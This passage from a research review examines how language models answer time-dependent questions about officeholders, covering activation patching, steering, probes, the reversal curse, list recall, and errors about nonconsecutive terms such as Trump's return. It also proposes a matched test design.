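| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 61 | 42 | 72 | 52 | 26 |
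| Qwen 2.5 7B | 78 | 28 | 85 | 62 | 18 |
| Mistral 7B | 79 | 15 | 82 | 29 | 24 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 81 | 19 | 82 | 38 | 31 |

The first method puts a short date cue such as "In 2022:" before the undated question. Its success rate of 61 to 81 percent is less impressive than it looks, because the table includes only cases that "As of 2022, who was …" had already reversed. The experiment does show that a different wording of the date often works too.

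The prompt "Answer with the current, most up-to-date fact" did much worse than a prompt that named a year, even though a person would read them as the same request. The model can match a named year with an officeholder, but "current" requires it to supply the year itself.

In the patching experiment, the researchers copied the state at the last token of the dated prompt into the undated one, one layer at a time. Patching the best layer reversed the order in 72 to 85 percent of cases. The best layer was late in every model, and patching had almost no effect in roughly the first 60 percent of layers. In Llama the best layer was the very last, so a patch there copies a nearly finished answer. This patch shows that the dated and undated prompts have led to different choices by that point, but not where the difference arose. Pham, Borkakoty and Hou (2026), in *Where Knowledge Collides*, used patching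 similarly to locate conflicts between facts in invented biographies.

The steering direction tests whether the date has a similar effect across many questions. For each relation, such as head of state, the researchers subtracted the state for the undated question from the state for the dated one and averaged the results:

Δ = average of [state with the date − state without it]

They then added a multiple of Δ to the state for an undated question, without changing the question's words. As a control, they added a random vector of the same length. Adding Δ worked much more often than adding the random vector in the two Qwen models, but only slightly more often in Mistral (29 against 24 percent) and Llama (38 against 31 percent). The random vectors probably worked as often as they did because the competing answers are often nearly tied, so any disturbance can change which one the model gives.

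In a stricter test on subjects not used to compute Δ, steering reversed 32 to 54 percent of conflicts. It also changed the preferred name in 15 to 22 percent of comparison records that had no conflict. Adding the same vector in layer 2 or 3 worked at least as well as adding it in the best layer for patching. The direction therefore affects which name the model prefers, at least in the Qwen models, but the results don't show that the preference is located in a single layer.

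All these percentages come from comparing just two names. When the researchers let the models write freely, no method produced the newer holder in more than 21 percent of the held-out conflict cases, and putting a year before the question did so in 1 to 15 percent. The models often gave a definition instead, such as "The head of state of Sri Lanka is the President." Instruction training usually prevents this, but these experiments can't show how often a chat assistant would name the right person.

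### Finding the conflicts without being told where they are

To use steering in practice, a system would have to identify which questions involve a conflict. Hossain and colleagues trained a linear probe, a simple classifier based on a weighted pattern in the model's internal state, to do this from the undated question alone. The probe's score is the chance that it ranks a random record with a conflict above a random record without one. Guessing would score 0.5, and the probe scored 0.47 to 0.66.

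An earlier version of the probe had scored 0.60 to 0.69, but its training and test data shared some subjects. At the main threshold, the corrected probe found only 3 to 23 percent of conflicts. When the researchers steered only the questions it flagged, the share of conflicts they reversed fell to between 3 and 8 percent.

This kind of probe therefore gives no obvious sign that a model is more likely to answer with an old name than the current one, though other methods might. Putting today's date in every prompt avoids the need to find the conflicts first.

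### Whether the older holder wins through repetition

Hossain and colleagues suggest that models favour the earlier officeholder because the training text mentions that person more often. As an invented example, suppose the text has 10 relevant sentences for each month of Trump's first term and 15 for each month of Biden's. The higher rate for Biden reflects the point made by Dhingra and colleagues that the web has more recent documents than old ones. If the text stops in July 2022, Trump has 480 sentences from 48 months and Biden has 270 from 18. Biden wouldn't catch up until September 2023, 32 months after taking office. Until then, a model that ignores dates would favour Trump, despite the heavier coverage of recent years.

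Old text can also enter a collection late. *Dated Data* (Cheng, Marone and colleagues, 2024) found that newer copies of the web contain many older pages, and that near-duplicates of outdated Wikipedia articles often survive attempts to remove them. A collection that runs to 2022 may therefore contain less about 2022 than its cutoff suggests.

Zhao, Brumbaugh and colleagues (2024), in *Set the Clock*, asked models undated questions that had at least five different answers between 2000 and 2023. Llama 2's answers best matched those for 2019, although its cutoff was September 2022. The researchers then fine-tuned its 70-billion-parameter version on 5,000 questions with answers for 2022, without mentioning the year. On questions from Wikipedia pages not used in the fine-tuning, its score for 2022 rose from 17.2 to 27.9 out of 100. The model had evidently learned more recent answers than the ones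 it had been giving. The researchers suspected that those answers had appeared too rarely in its training text, but they didn't examine the text to check.

Hossain and colleagues' evidence is just as indirect. In the three larger models, conflicts were most common for handovers in 2020 and 2021. Llama, which has the latest cutoff, also had many for 2022 to 2024. Repetition would produce this pattern, because a recent successor has had little time to accumulate mentions. But the researchers did not count how often each name appeared in the training text. The models they compared also differ in size, training text and vocabulary, any of which could affect the rate of conflict.

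There is better evidence that frequency can have such an effect in general. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) found that models recall a fact more reliably the more often it occurs in their training text. That is only a correlation, but *When the Wrong Key Wins* (2026) reports an experiment in which researchers started each time from the same model and varied how often two competing candidates appeared with certain keywords. The model had almost no preference when exposure was equal, but its preference shifted towards the more frequent pairing when exposure was unequal. This shift was about ten times as strong in a Ministral model as in a Llama model. The experiment didn't involve office holders or dates.

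The order of the training data also matters. Zhao and Zhu (2026), in *Specialists Learn Faster*, trained small models on the changing jobs and studies of 25,000 invented people. The records were the same in every case, so frequency could not explain any difference between the models. Models trained on the records in chronological order did well on the latest facts and badly on earlier years, even when the question gave the year. Models trained on them in random order did reasonably well on all years.

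Training on one fact after another can thus favour the newest. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) found the same tendency in a model that was taught facts in sequence. When the model failed on an earlier fact, about 69 percent of its answers gave the newest one instead. Yet after training on repeated statements, the facts it could no longer give still had about 69 percent of their original gain in log-probability. Most pretraining mixes text from different years, which gives repetition more chance to influence the answer. A later stage with newer text, like the one that moved OLMo2's tense year, could shift answers back towards newer facts.

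## One person in several roles and one role with several holders

Most of the questions so far have asked who held an office. A question that asks which office a person held may have more than one right answer, even when it gives an exact date.

The US presidency is one office with successive holders. A person can also hold several offices in succession, as Joe Biden did. He was a senator from 1973 to 2009, vice president from 2009 to 2017 and president from 2021 to 2025. Some people hold several offices at once. In mid-2023, Ulf Kristersson was prime minister of Sweden, leader of the Moderate Party and a member of the Swedish parliament.

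| Question | Right answer |
|---|---|
| Who was US president in mid-2022? | Biden |
| Who has been US president since 2009? | Obama, Trump and Biden |
| Which federal office did Biden hold in mid-2012? | Vice president |
| Which federal offices has Biden held? | Senator, vice president and president |
| Which offices did Kristersson hold in mid-2023? | Prime minister, party leader and member of parliament |

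The function h, which gives the president at a time t, shows why the last question needs a list. Give every office o a function of its own, hₒ. If the office has only one holder at a time, hₒ(t) is one person or nobody. The offices that a person p holds at t form a set:

offices(p, t) = {o : hₒ(t) = p}

This set can have any number of members. It was empty for Biden in mid-2019, and it included both prime minister and party leader for Kristersson in mid-2023. (His seat in parliament doesn't fit the formula, because many people are members of parliament at once.) A test that accepts only one completion of "In 2023, Ulf Kristersson held the position of" would therefore mark some correct answers wrong. Niwa and colleagues used only years with a single right answer. They found that the balance between a model's two routes for the date differs between positions and sports teams.

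### "The president" as an office and as a person

"The president signs bills" is about whoever holds the office, so it stays true after every handover, while "The president visited his mother" is about one man. Anderson and Löbner point out in *Roles and the compositional semantics of role-denoting relational adjectives* that the adjective "presidential" has only the official sense, so a president's visit to his mother is not a presidential visit. The president's desk may be the one in his home study, but the presidential desk is the one for official work, and it can exist while there is no president.

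In *Reference and definite descriptions*, the philosopher Keith Donnellan (1966) drew a related distinction between two uses of a description, and argued that the same sentence can have either use. An attributive use is about whoever fits the description, and a referential use is about a particular person the speaker has in mind. Suppose someone said in October 2024, "The president will sign this bill next spring." The sentence was about Biden if the speaker used it referentially, but if they used it attributively, it was about whoever would be president that spring, who turned out to be Trump.

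A date in the sentence doesn't always settle which person it is about. "In 1990, the president owned casinos in Atlantic City" is false of George H. W. Bush, who was president in 1990, but true of Trump, who is president in 2026:

Owned(h(1990), 1990) is false

Owned(h(2026), 1990) is true

The time used to identify the person can differ from the time when that person owned the casinos, and a date cue may give only one of them.

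In the examples so far, "the president" ends up referring to a person, even if the choice of person depends on the time. Some sentences are about the function itself. The standard illustration is a puzzle from the linguist Barbara Partee:

The temperature is rising.

The temperature is ninety.

Therefore, ninety is rising.

The conclusion is absurd, but the argument seems to follow Leibniz's law: if x has a property and x is identical to y, then y has that property too. Löbner, in *The Partee Paradox*, gives a version about the presidency, written while Trump was in his first term:

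The president of the US will change in 2021.

The president of the US is Melania Trump's husband.

Therefore, Melania Trump's husband will change in 2021.

Here "change" means "be replaced". The logician Richard Montague's solution was that the premise "The temperature is ninety" is about the temperature's present value, or extension, while the premise "The temperature is rising" is about its intension. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Montague Semantics* (2011) describes an intension as a function from possible worlds and moments of time. If we consider only the actual world, the intension of "the president of the US" is h.

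Now let m be the function that gives Melania Trump's husband at each time, and let Change(f, 2021) mean that f has a different value before and after noon on 20 January 2021. Then:

h(2020) = m(2020) = Trump

Change(h, 2021) is true, because the value goes from Trump to Biden

Change(m, 2021) is false, because the value is Trump both before and after

The second premise makes the values of h and m equal in 2020 but not the functions themselves, so we can't use Leibniz's law to replace h with m in the first premise. But if "change" means "become different", the argument is valid, because both sentences are then about the man. Löbner notes that the German verb *wechseln* allows only the replacement reading here. "Replace", "appoint" and "oust" also often apply to a role, as in "The party ousted its leader".

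Löbner finds a similar pattern with "know". If Sue knows the capital of Vanuatu, she may be familiar with the city or just able to name it. In the naming sense, knowledge doesn't carry over from one description to another. Someone who could name the Swedish prime minister in 2023 might not have been able to name the leader of the Moderate Party, even though the answer was the same.

### From the person to the office and back

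A person who learns that Kristersson is prime minister of Sweden can usually answer both "Which office does Kristersson hold?" and "Who is prime minister of Sweden?" A language model may be able to answer only one of them.

Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, fine-tuned GPT-3 on statements about invented celebrities, such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". Each fact in the test appeared in 30 wordings, but always in the same order. To help the model learn that such statements work in both directions, the researchers also included other facts in both orders. They then asked about the test facts in both orders:

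| Order in training | Right when the question kept the order | Right when the question reversed it |
|---|---|---|
| Name, then description | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Description, then name | 96.7% | 0.1% |

When a reversed question asked for a name, the models gave the right name no higher probability than a random one from the training set. GPT-4 had a weaker form of the problem with real people. It could name a celebrity's parent 79 percent of the time, but in only 33 percent of those cases could it name the celebrity when given the parent, even though one right answer in ten attempts counted as a success. Models could easily reverse a statement in the prompt, however.

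The usual explanation is that models learn to predict text from left to right. Training on "Kristersson is prime minister of Sweden" raises

P(prime minister of Sweden | Kristersson is)

but, as *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) explains, such an example does not directly reinforce the reverse prediction:

P(Kristersson | the prime minister of Sweden is)

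Text about US presidents contains both orders many times, so the problem should be more serious for obscure offices.

Later researchers reduced the problem by changing the training. Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, trained on each text both forwards and backwards, keeping names and other chosen phrases intact. Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, changed the training data in a different way and raised a 1-billion-parameter model's success on reversed questions from near zero to 50 percent.

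A model that answers in both directions may still have learned two separate facts. Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, studied training methods that hide some words and have the model restore them. Models trained this way correctly answered 17 to 100 percent of reversed questions on three benchmarks. When the researchers never hid the name that a reversed question would ask for, accuracy fell to 0 percent on all three. The internal states for a fact and its reverse were also far apart, and the researchers found no consistent linear relation between them. These results fit two separate entries better than one shared entry, although the models could have a more complicated link that these tests would miss.

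After a handover, a model may have to learn separately that Trump is president and that the president is Trump. *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) notes that editing a model's weights can change a fact in one direction without changing it in the other.

Evidence from larger models suggests that they often store the reverse link but have difficulty using it. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. Direct questions asked for whichever of two names or terms came later in the source text, and reverse questions asked for the earlier one. The comparison included only facts that a model could reproduce in their original context. Without written reasoning, GPT-5 recalled 82.9 percent of these facts from direct questions and 74 percent from reverse ones. When the questions were multiple-choice,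 none of the 13 models did clearly worse on the reverse ones. Reasoning before answering also narrowed GPT-5's gap from 9 points to 2.

Calderon and colleagues included only facts that don't change over time. Reverse questions about an office may be harder, because the model must also distinguish the right name from those of earlier holders.

### How a model lists several answers

When a question has several right answers, a model has to recall them and avoid giving the same one twice. Yan and Jia (2025), in *Promote, Suppress, Iterate*, studied how two models do this with prompts such as "List three cities from China". The table gives the share of lists in which all three answers were right:

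| Subject of the list | Number of lists | Llama 3 8B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cities in a country | 168 | 72.6% | 69.0% |
| Songs by an artist | 2,077 | 12.6% | 9.9% |
| Films with an actor | 8,790 | 14.6% | 11.0% |

Strict marking accounts for some of the low scores. For example, "Mission: Impossible" was marked wrong if the answer key had only "Mission: Impossible – Fallout". Yan and Jia analysed only the correct lists.

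At the start of each new answer, researchers converted the output of every attention and MLP layer into scores for possible next tokens, positive if the layer makes the token more likely and negative if it makes it less likely. Suppose the model has written "1. Beijing 2. Shanghai 3." In the middle layers, attention copies information about China to the last token. The MLPs then raise the scores of Beijing, Shanghai and Guangzhou, even though the first two are already on the list. From about layer 28 of 32, attention to the earlier answers lowers the scores of Beijing and Shanghai, and the MLPs lower them further, which leaves Guangzhou with the highest score of the three.

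The researchers checked that the answer depended on the subject and the earlier answers by adding noise to one or the other, then restoring individual states. In both cases, the best restoration raised the probability of the right answer by about 55 percentage points. They also blocked the last token's attention to earlier answers, which showed that those answers help the MLPs promote new answers as well as suppress repeats. Recall and suppression may not be fully separate, since the attention heads that often promoted answers also tended to suppress them often.

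Yan and Jia conclude that the models promote all possible answers, but they tracked only the three answers that each model went on to give. The experiment doesn't show that a model promotes every Chinese city it knows.

Suppressing earlier answers works well for a list of Biden's offices, which are all different. It could cause trouble in a list of presidents since 2009 in order of succession, which should read Obama, Trump, Biden, Trump. Here is an invented example of the scores for the fourth name:

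| Name | Score after recall | After subtracting 4 from names already given | After subtracting 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trump | 9 | 5 | 3 |
| Biden | 8 | 4 | 2 |
| Obama | 7 | 3 | 1 |
| Bush | 4 | 4 | 4 |

With the weaker suppression the model would still name Trump, but with the stronger one it would name Bush. Yan and Jia's results don't show which is more realistic, because every list they studied had three different answers. A year beside each entry could also raise Trump's score again. Suppression isn't absolute in every model, since several of the small models trained by He and colleagues completed a list of presidents with "Joe Biden" for 2025, immediately after his entry for 2021.

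### Lists of offices with their dates

Yan and Jia asked for exactly three answers. To list every office a person has held, a model also has to continue until the list is complete and give the right dates. Dumitru, Venktesh V and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating List Construction and Temporal Understanding capabilities of Large Language Models*, built a benchmark of 1,655 such questions from Wikipedia's infoboxes, the summary tables beside its articles. Of these, 881 ask for a person's political positions and have 5.5 answers on average. The other 774 ask for an athlete's teams and have 11.8 answers on average.

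Precision is the share of a model's answers that are right, and recall is the share of the right answers that it gives. For each position or team that the model correctly names, two further scores compare the years it gives, G, with the expected years, E:

overlap = |E ∩ G| / |E|

Jaccard = |E ∩ G| / |E ∪ G|

If a model dates Biden's vice presidency to 2007–2017 instead of 2009–2017, the overlap is 9/9, or 1, because the answer includes every expected year. The Jaccard score is 9/11, or 0.82, because it also penalizes the two extra years. A single interval from 2017 to 2026 for Trump's two terms would also have an overlap of 1, but its Jaccard score would be 0.7.

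The next table compares answers from memory with answers based on documents. For the middle rows, a keyword search supplied three Wikipedia infoboxes. For the last rows, the researchers supplied the correct infobox.

| Model and source | Precision | Recall | Overlap | Jaccard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini, memory | 0.62 | 0.49 | 0.61 | 0.55 |
| Mistral 7B, memory | 0.53 | 0.31 | 0.44 | 0.36 |
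| GPT-4o mini, search | 0.74 | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.73 |
| Mistral 7B, search | 0.75 | 0.55 | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| GPT-4o mini, correct infobox | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.95 |
| Mistral 7B, correct infobox | 0.94 | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.82 |

When answering from memory, GPT-4o mini omitted about half of the right answers and Mistral about two thirds. One answer about Kristersson gave only two of his six positions, party leader and member of parliament, and started his current period in parliament in 2006 instead of 2014. Dumitru and colleagues found that models often left out less well-known organizations, but that can't explain why this answer left out his time as prime minister. He took office in 2022, so the model may have had little text about it.

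Some of the date errors may come from the answer key. The researchers made the benchmark in 2024 and took a missing end date to mean that the person was still in office. Their example gives Biden's presidency as 2021–2024 because they recorded it in 2024, although his term ran until January 2025. A model that gave the correct dates would therefore lose marks on the Jaccard score.

Another set of questions gave the time indirectly, for example by asking which positions the Canadian politician Rob Nicholson held after serving as minister of national defence. One answer correctly included foreign minister but missed his later role as the opposition's justice spokesman. It also wrongly listed minister of national defence and minister of justice, a post he had held earlier. GPT-4o mini's precision on these questions was 0.45 from memory and 0.83 when given the correct infobox.

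The high scores with the correct infobox mostly measure reading comprehension, since the answer key came from the same infobox. Finding the correct infobox was harder. When GPT-4o mini used one search method that matched by meaning instead of keywords, its combined score for precision and recall was 0.51, no better than the 0.53 it achieved from memory. Even when the correct infobox was present, adding a single unrelated one noticeably lowered Mistral's scores, and irrelevant infoboxes that a search had ranked as relevant lowered them more than random ones did.

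## What goes wrong with nonconsecutive terms

Trump appears twice in any list of presidents since 2009, so models can make mistakes about him that they can't make about Obama or Biden. No published experiment seems to have tested whether models make more errors about returning officeholders than about others, either among US presidents or among leaders elsewhere. The evidence is indirect and comes mainly from an experiment on software facts and from news reports about single chatbot answers.

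### The presidents that tests leave out

Wongchamcharoen and Glasserman (2025), in *Do Large Language Models (LLMs) Understand Chronology?*, gave models shuffled lists of 2 to 43 US presidents and asked for them in chronological order. They removed Cleveland and Trump because it was unclear, for example, whether Trump should come before or after Biden. Trump belongs in both places, which is a problem only because the lists consist of people. "Trump's first term" and "Trump's second term" each have one place in the order. The screening step had the same limitation, because a president could enter a list only if the model had given the year that presidency began, and for Trump both 2017 and 2025 are right.

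GPT-4.1 sorted 96 percent of the two-name lists perfectly, 36 percent of the ten-name lists and none of the lists with 30 names or more. It put the full list of 43 names in almost perfect order, but in 95 percent of trials it also added names, an average of 1.65 per trial. According to the researchers, the added names were always presidents missing from the prompt. Only Cleveland and Trump were missing from this one, so the model must have added them. That may be why it never matched the full list exactly, since one extra name moves every later president by a place. The researchers don't report where Trump appeared or whether the model listed either man twice.

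Claude 3.7 Sonnet made no mistakes at any length when it could write out its reasoning first, and GPT-5 also made none at medium or high reasoning effort. In one example, Claude first listed the presidents' terms and marked the names that were not in the prompt. A model that lists the terms can include Trump's two terms separately, so any weakness with people who return to an office may be smaller in models that reason before they answer.

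Other datasets leave out returns or record them like any other change of officeholder. Khodja and colleagues excluded returns so that they could count every date outside a term as wrong. Each record in Huang and colleagues' dataset pairs someone who took over after 1 January 2023 with the most recent predecessor who was a different person. Trump's return would appear as a change from Biden to Trump, just as a first-time president's arrival would, and the record would have no question about 2018.

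*PAT-Questions* (2024) includes questions about who held a post before the current holder. It defines the previous holder as whoever held the post just before the current holder's start date. If that date is 2025, the answer for the US presidency is Biden, but a program that used Trump's earliest start date would return Obama. *Concept Incongruence* (2025) has an answer key for questions about numbered presidents, such as the 24th. The key lists Cleveland twice, but it stops at Biden, the 46th, and gives Trump only the years 2017 to 2021.

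### When an old value comes back

The closest measurement comes from software. In *When Old Facts Return*, Yadav (2026) tested a memory system for AI agents on 130 facts about programs, each of which changed from value A to value B. Yadav, who works for a company that makes such a system, entered all the old statements and then all the new ones. A 7-billion-parameter model using this memory gave the current value for 98.5 percent of questions.

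Yadav then re-entered the old statements word for word, as if an agent had reopened an outdated file. Nothing had changed in the software, so B was still correct. But the memory treated each repeated statement as a change back to A, and accuracy fell to 10.8 percent.

Yadav fixed this with a simple rule: once the memory had replaced a value, it would not restore that value just because the old statement appeared again. Accuracy rose to 97.7 percent, but Yadav devised the rule after seeing the failure and tested it on the same cases. Applied to an office, the rule assumes that no former holder ever returns. It would have kept Biden as president after 20 January 2025 unless the memory also received a trusted signal that the office had changed hands. Yadav acknowledges this drawback but did not measure it, because the data had no confirmed returns.

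Yadav also proves that no fixed rule can handle both situations if it has only the values and the order in which they arrive. Suppose a system reads these three sentences:

1. Trump is president.
2. Biden is president.
3. Trump is president.

The current president is Biden if the third sentence comes from a 2018 article that the system is reading again, and Trump if it comes from a 2026 article. The input is the same in both cases, so a rule that always gives the same output for the same input must be wrong in one of them. A date on the third article or a report of the second inauguration would resolve the ambiguity. A language model usually can't even rely on the order of the articles, because its training text isn't sorted by date.

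### Three wrong answers from chatbots

News reports describe three cases in which a chatbot got the presidency wrong after Trump returned to office. One way to tell whether his return contributed to each mistake is to ask whether the same mistake could have happened if Kamala Harris had won the 2024 election.

On 23 January 2025, three days after the inauguration, a reporter asked Meta's chatbot to name the president. According to Reuters' *Meta seeks urgent fix to AI chatbot's confusion* (2025), it answered that Joe Biden was the current president, then added that "Donald Trump was sworn in as the president on January 20, 2025". The chatbot evidently had the newer information but did not correct its first sentence. Meta started an emergency procedure to fix the problem, and a spokesperson said that all such systems sometimes return outdated results.

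If Harris had won, the chatbot could just as easily have made this mistake by naming Biden and then adding that Harris had taken office. In tests by Dhingra and colleagues, a model trained without dates made a similar error about an ordinary handover when it named Janet Yellen as chair of the Federal Reserve in 2019, although Jerome Powell had replaced her the year before.

In August 2025 the technology site The Register reported that gpt-oss-20b, a small open model from OpenAI, gave the wrong winner of the 2024 election. Briefly's *OpenAI's open LLMs can't believe that Trump is president* quotes the model's answer that Biden had won a second term and "remains the sitting president as of August 2025". In other attempts the model refused to answer, warned that the election came after its training cutoff, or named a winner who doesn't exist.

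OpenAI's *gpt oss*, the document published with the model, gives the cutoff as June 2024, the month before Biden ended his re-election campaign. The training data could not include the election result, so Biden was a reasonable guess, but the model stated it as fact and added that official vote counts confirmed it. It could have given the same answer if Harris had won. The Register could not reproduce the error in the larger gpt-oss-120b, which has the same cutoff, so missing text is only part of the explanation.

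*DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) reports a milder version. The researchers gave DeepSeek-R1 a passage describing Trump's victory as the second return to the presidency in US history and asked who would be president in 2025. The model correctly answered Trump but called the election results "hypothetical". It might have said the same about any winner it had not encountered in training.

The error on America.gov is harder to explain without Trump's return to office. The US government launched the website, which has an AI chatbot, on 29 September 2026. When a user asked whether a president had ever been criminally indicted, the chatbot replied that "former President Donald J. Trump" had been. Raw Story's *Trump's ‘woke’ government chatbot sparks mockery hours after launch for 'betraying' him* (2026) reports this from a screenshot posted by the media company MeidasTouch.

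"Former President" was the wrong title for Trump in September 2026 only because he had returned to office. If Harris had won, it would still have been correct. For four years, accurate text had used that title for Trump, but it had never done so for Harris, so the chatbot could have called her a former president only by inventing the title.

The chatbot had information about the 2024 election, so a lack of it does not explain why it called Trump a former president. ABC News' *Trump touts America.gov, but government-sourced AI answers undercut many statements* (2026) reports that when Associated Press reporters tested the site on the same day, the chatbot answered a question about a third term by saying that Trump had "already been elected twice (2016 and 2024)".

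The title "former president" most likely came from documents about the indictments. All four indictments date from 2023, when Trump was out of office, and the government sources that the chatbot draws on would have called him the former president at the time. The chatbot may have copied the phrase. In English, a title can also match the time of an event, as in "In 2023, prosecutors indicted the former president". But the chatbot's answer gave no year, so a reader would take "former" to describe Trump's position now.

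The evidence is one screenshot, and the test soon became difficult to repeat because the site began to refuse political questions while Trump was still speaking at the launch. According to Raw Story's *White House says new AI chatbot will be 'updated'* (2026), a White House official told CNN that the site "will continue to be updated". The official did not explain the error. This is the best available example of a mistake that can happen only when someone returns to office, but it doesn't show how often chatbots make such mistakes or exactly what caused this one.

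### Six possible causes

A model could get an officeholder's return wrong in at least six ways, and each would produce a different pattern of wrong answers. The first five concern a model whose training text runs to mid-2026 and therefore covers Trump's return.

The model may merge the two terms into one and name Trump as president in 2022. Llama 2's answer that Vladimir Putin was Russia's president in 2009, during Dmitry Medvedev's term, fits this pattern. But Putin was prime minister at the time and much better known than Medvedev, so his fame could explain the answer equally well.

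A model could also produce this error without storing a merged interval. Khodja and colleagues found that the probability of a name falls only gradually outside the person's term. They tested only single terms, but suppose that the effects of two terms add up, and that each effect halves with every year of distance. In mid-2023, Trump's first term had been over for about 2.5 years and his second was about 1.5 years away. If the strength inside a term is 1, the strength of Trump's name in mid-2023 is

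2^(−2.5) + 2^(−1.5) ≈ 0.18 + 0.35 = 0.53

If Harris had taken office in 2025, Trump would have had 0.18 and Harris 0.35. Biden has the highest value in both cases, but the second-highest value is larger when the same person serves before and after him. So a return to office could cause errors mainly in questions about whoever served between the two terms.

A model may also recall only the first term. Text about 2017 to 2021 has had longer to accumulate, and a model that connects each president with one start date might store 2017 for Trump. It would then name Biden, or nobody, as president in 2026 and give Trump's dates as 2017 to 2021. A single wrong date would not be enough to diagnose this fault, because Dumitru and colleagues found that models also misdate the start or end of ordinary terms, even when they have documents to consult.

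Even a model that has both of Trump's terms right could wrongly call him a "former president". It might correctly name him as the president in 2026 and still use the label in an answer about something else, as the America.gov chatbot did. Text from 2021 to 2025 routinely called him a former president. The label stays true of most presidents once they leave office, so training gives a model little evidence that it can stop being true.

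A model may also predict a new person at every handover. Of the 46 handovers between the 47 presidencies, 44 brought in someone who had never been president. The exceptions are Cleveland's return in 1893 and Trump's in 2025. A model that relied on this pattern would name someone like Harris or JD Vance for 2026. When a model lists the presidents in order, its tendency to suppress names already on the list could have the same effect.

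Confusing people with presidencies would produce wrong numbers instead of wrong names. Humans make this mistake too. *Sparse Correspondence Analysis for Contingency Tables* (2020) has an appendix called "The 45 presidents of the United States" that lists Cleveland twice, so it names only 44 people. Wongchamcharoen and Glasserman make the opposite mistake, writing that the country has had 45 presidencies. If a model gave each person one number, Cleveland would be only the 22nd president and everyone after Benjamin Harrison would have a number one lower. Biden would be the 45th president and there would be no 46th or 47th, but questions that give a year would be unaffected.

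The last cause is outdated training data, which isn't specific to nonconsecutive terms. A model whose data ends in 2023 will probably name Biden as president in 2026, and it will make the same mistake about other offices that have changed hands since then.

The table shows what each cause predicts. The correct names are Trump for 2018, Biden for 2022 and Trump for 2026.

| Cause | 2018 | 2022 | 2026 | Another sign |
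|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two terms merged | Trump | Trump | Trump | Gives Trump's dates as 2017 to the present |
| Only the first term recalled | Trump | Biden | Biden or nobody | Gives Trump's dates as 2017 to 2021 |
| "Former president" label | Trump | Biden | Usually Trump | Calls the sitting president "former" |
| New person expected | Trump | Biden | Someone who has never been president | Leaves Trump's second term out of a list |
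| Persons confused with presidencies | Trump | Biden | Trump | Names Biden as the 45th president |
| Text ends in 2023 | Trump | Biden | Biden | Wrong about other recent handovers too |
| Text ends in 2019 | Trump | Trump | Trump | Cannot say when Biden was president |

Some causes of error produce the same three names, so a test needs more questions to tell them apart. A model that recalls only Trump's first term can give the same answers as one whose training text ends in 2023. Asking who was prime minister of Canada in mid-2025 would help separate them, because Mark Carney first took that office in March 2025. If a model answers Carney but gives Biden as the US president for the same date, it has learned about events after Trump's return, so the error isn't explained by training text that ends too early.

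### Right by accident

A model whose training text ends in 2019 has no information about Trump's second term, but it gives the same names as a model that has merged his two terms into one. The first model's answer for December 2026 is right only because Trump happens to be back in office.

*Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) looked for the training passages that most influenced a model's answer about the first US president. One passage, written during Trump's first term, states that "the 45th and current president is Donald Trump" and that he has held the office since 20 January 2017. A model that learned this sentence would have named the current president correctly until January 2021, incorrectly until January 2025, and correctly since then, without any change to its weights. Someone who tested it only in 2020 and 2026 would conclude that it had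 stayed up to date.

If a model says that the current president, Donald Trump, took office in 2017, it has identified the right person but the wrong term. Asking who was president in 2022 can also reveal the error, because the model will probably name Trump instead of Biden.

The preference for an earlier holder can also produce a correct answer by accident. Since January 2025, any bias towards Trump's name over Biden's has favoured the right answer to who is president. So models may do better on undated questions about returning holders than about newcomers, even if they have learned nothing about the return.

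### A test with matched handovers

A proper test would compare returning holders with other people who took office at about the same time. The two US examples are far too few, but other offices have had returns as well:

| Person | Office | Holders in between | Date of return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shinzo Abe | Prime minister of Japan | 5 | December 2012 |
| Bob Iger | Chief executive of Disney | 1 | November 2022 |
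| Benjamin Netanyahu | Prime minister of Israel | 2 | December 2022 |
| Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva | President of Brazil | 3 | January 2023 |
| Donald Tusk | Prime minister of Poland | 3 | December 2023 |
| Donald Trump | President of the US | 1 | January 2025 |

The number of holders in between matters because a model that merges separate terms into one would make errors about all of those holders. Netanyahu also returned to office in 2009, but his row covers only his latest return.

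In the simplest case, when a former officeholder returns, the sequence is A, B, A, while an ordinary succession is A, B, C. Each return should be matched with an ordinary succession in the same kind of office, with handovers at about the same dates. Otherwise a difference might only reflect how much training text the model has from each period. The people should also be about equally famous. Khodja and colleagues measured fame by the median number of monthly visits to a person's Wikipedia article. That measure would work here if it counted only visits from before the return.

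How often a name appears in the training text is the hardest factor to match. A returning holder's name appears in reports from two terms, so it usually has more mentions than any single name in the ordinary succession. One comparison could match mentions term by term, and a second could match the first holder's total. If an effect appears in the first comparison but disappears in the second, the extra mentions are probably responsible. Researchers could count the names in the training text of models that publish it, such as OLMo2.

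The questions would cover four times: the first term, the gap, the second term and the present, with no date given for the last. For each time t, the quantity of interest is the difference in errors:

D(t) = error rate for returns at t − error rate for matched ordinary successions at t

A positive D means that the return made the question harder. The causes predict these values for the three dated questions:

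| Cause | First term | Gap | Second term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two terms merged | 0 | positive | 0 |
| Only the first term recalled | 0 | 0 | positive |
| "Former president" label | 0 | 0 | 0 or positive |
| New person expected | 0 | 0 | positive |
| Persons confused with presidencies | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Text ends during the gap | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Text ends during the first term | 0 | 0 | negative |

The negative value in the last row results from the accident described above. A model that has learned only the first holder will give A for every later date, which is right for the third term in A, B, A but wrong in A, B, C. To avoid counting such accidents as learned facts, researchers should analyse models separately according to whether their training text ends before the gap, during it or after A's return.

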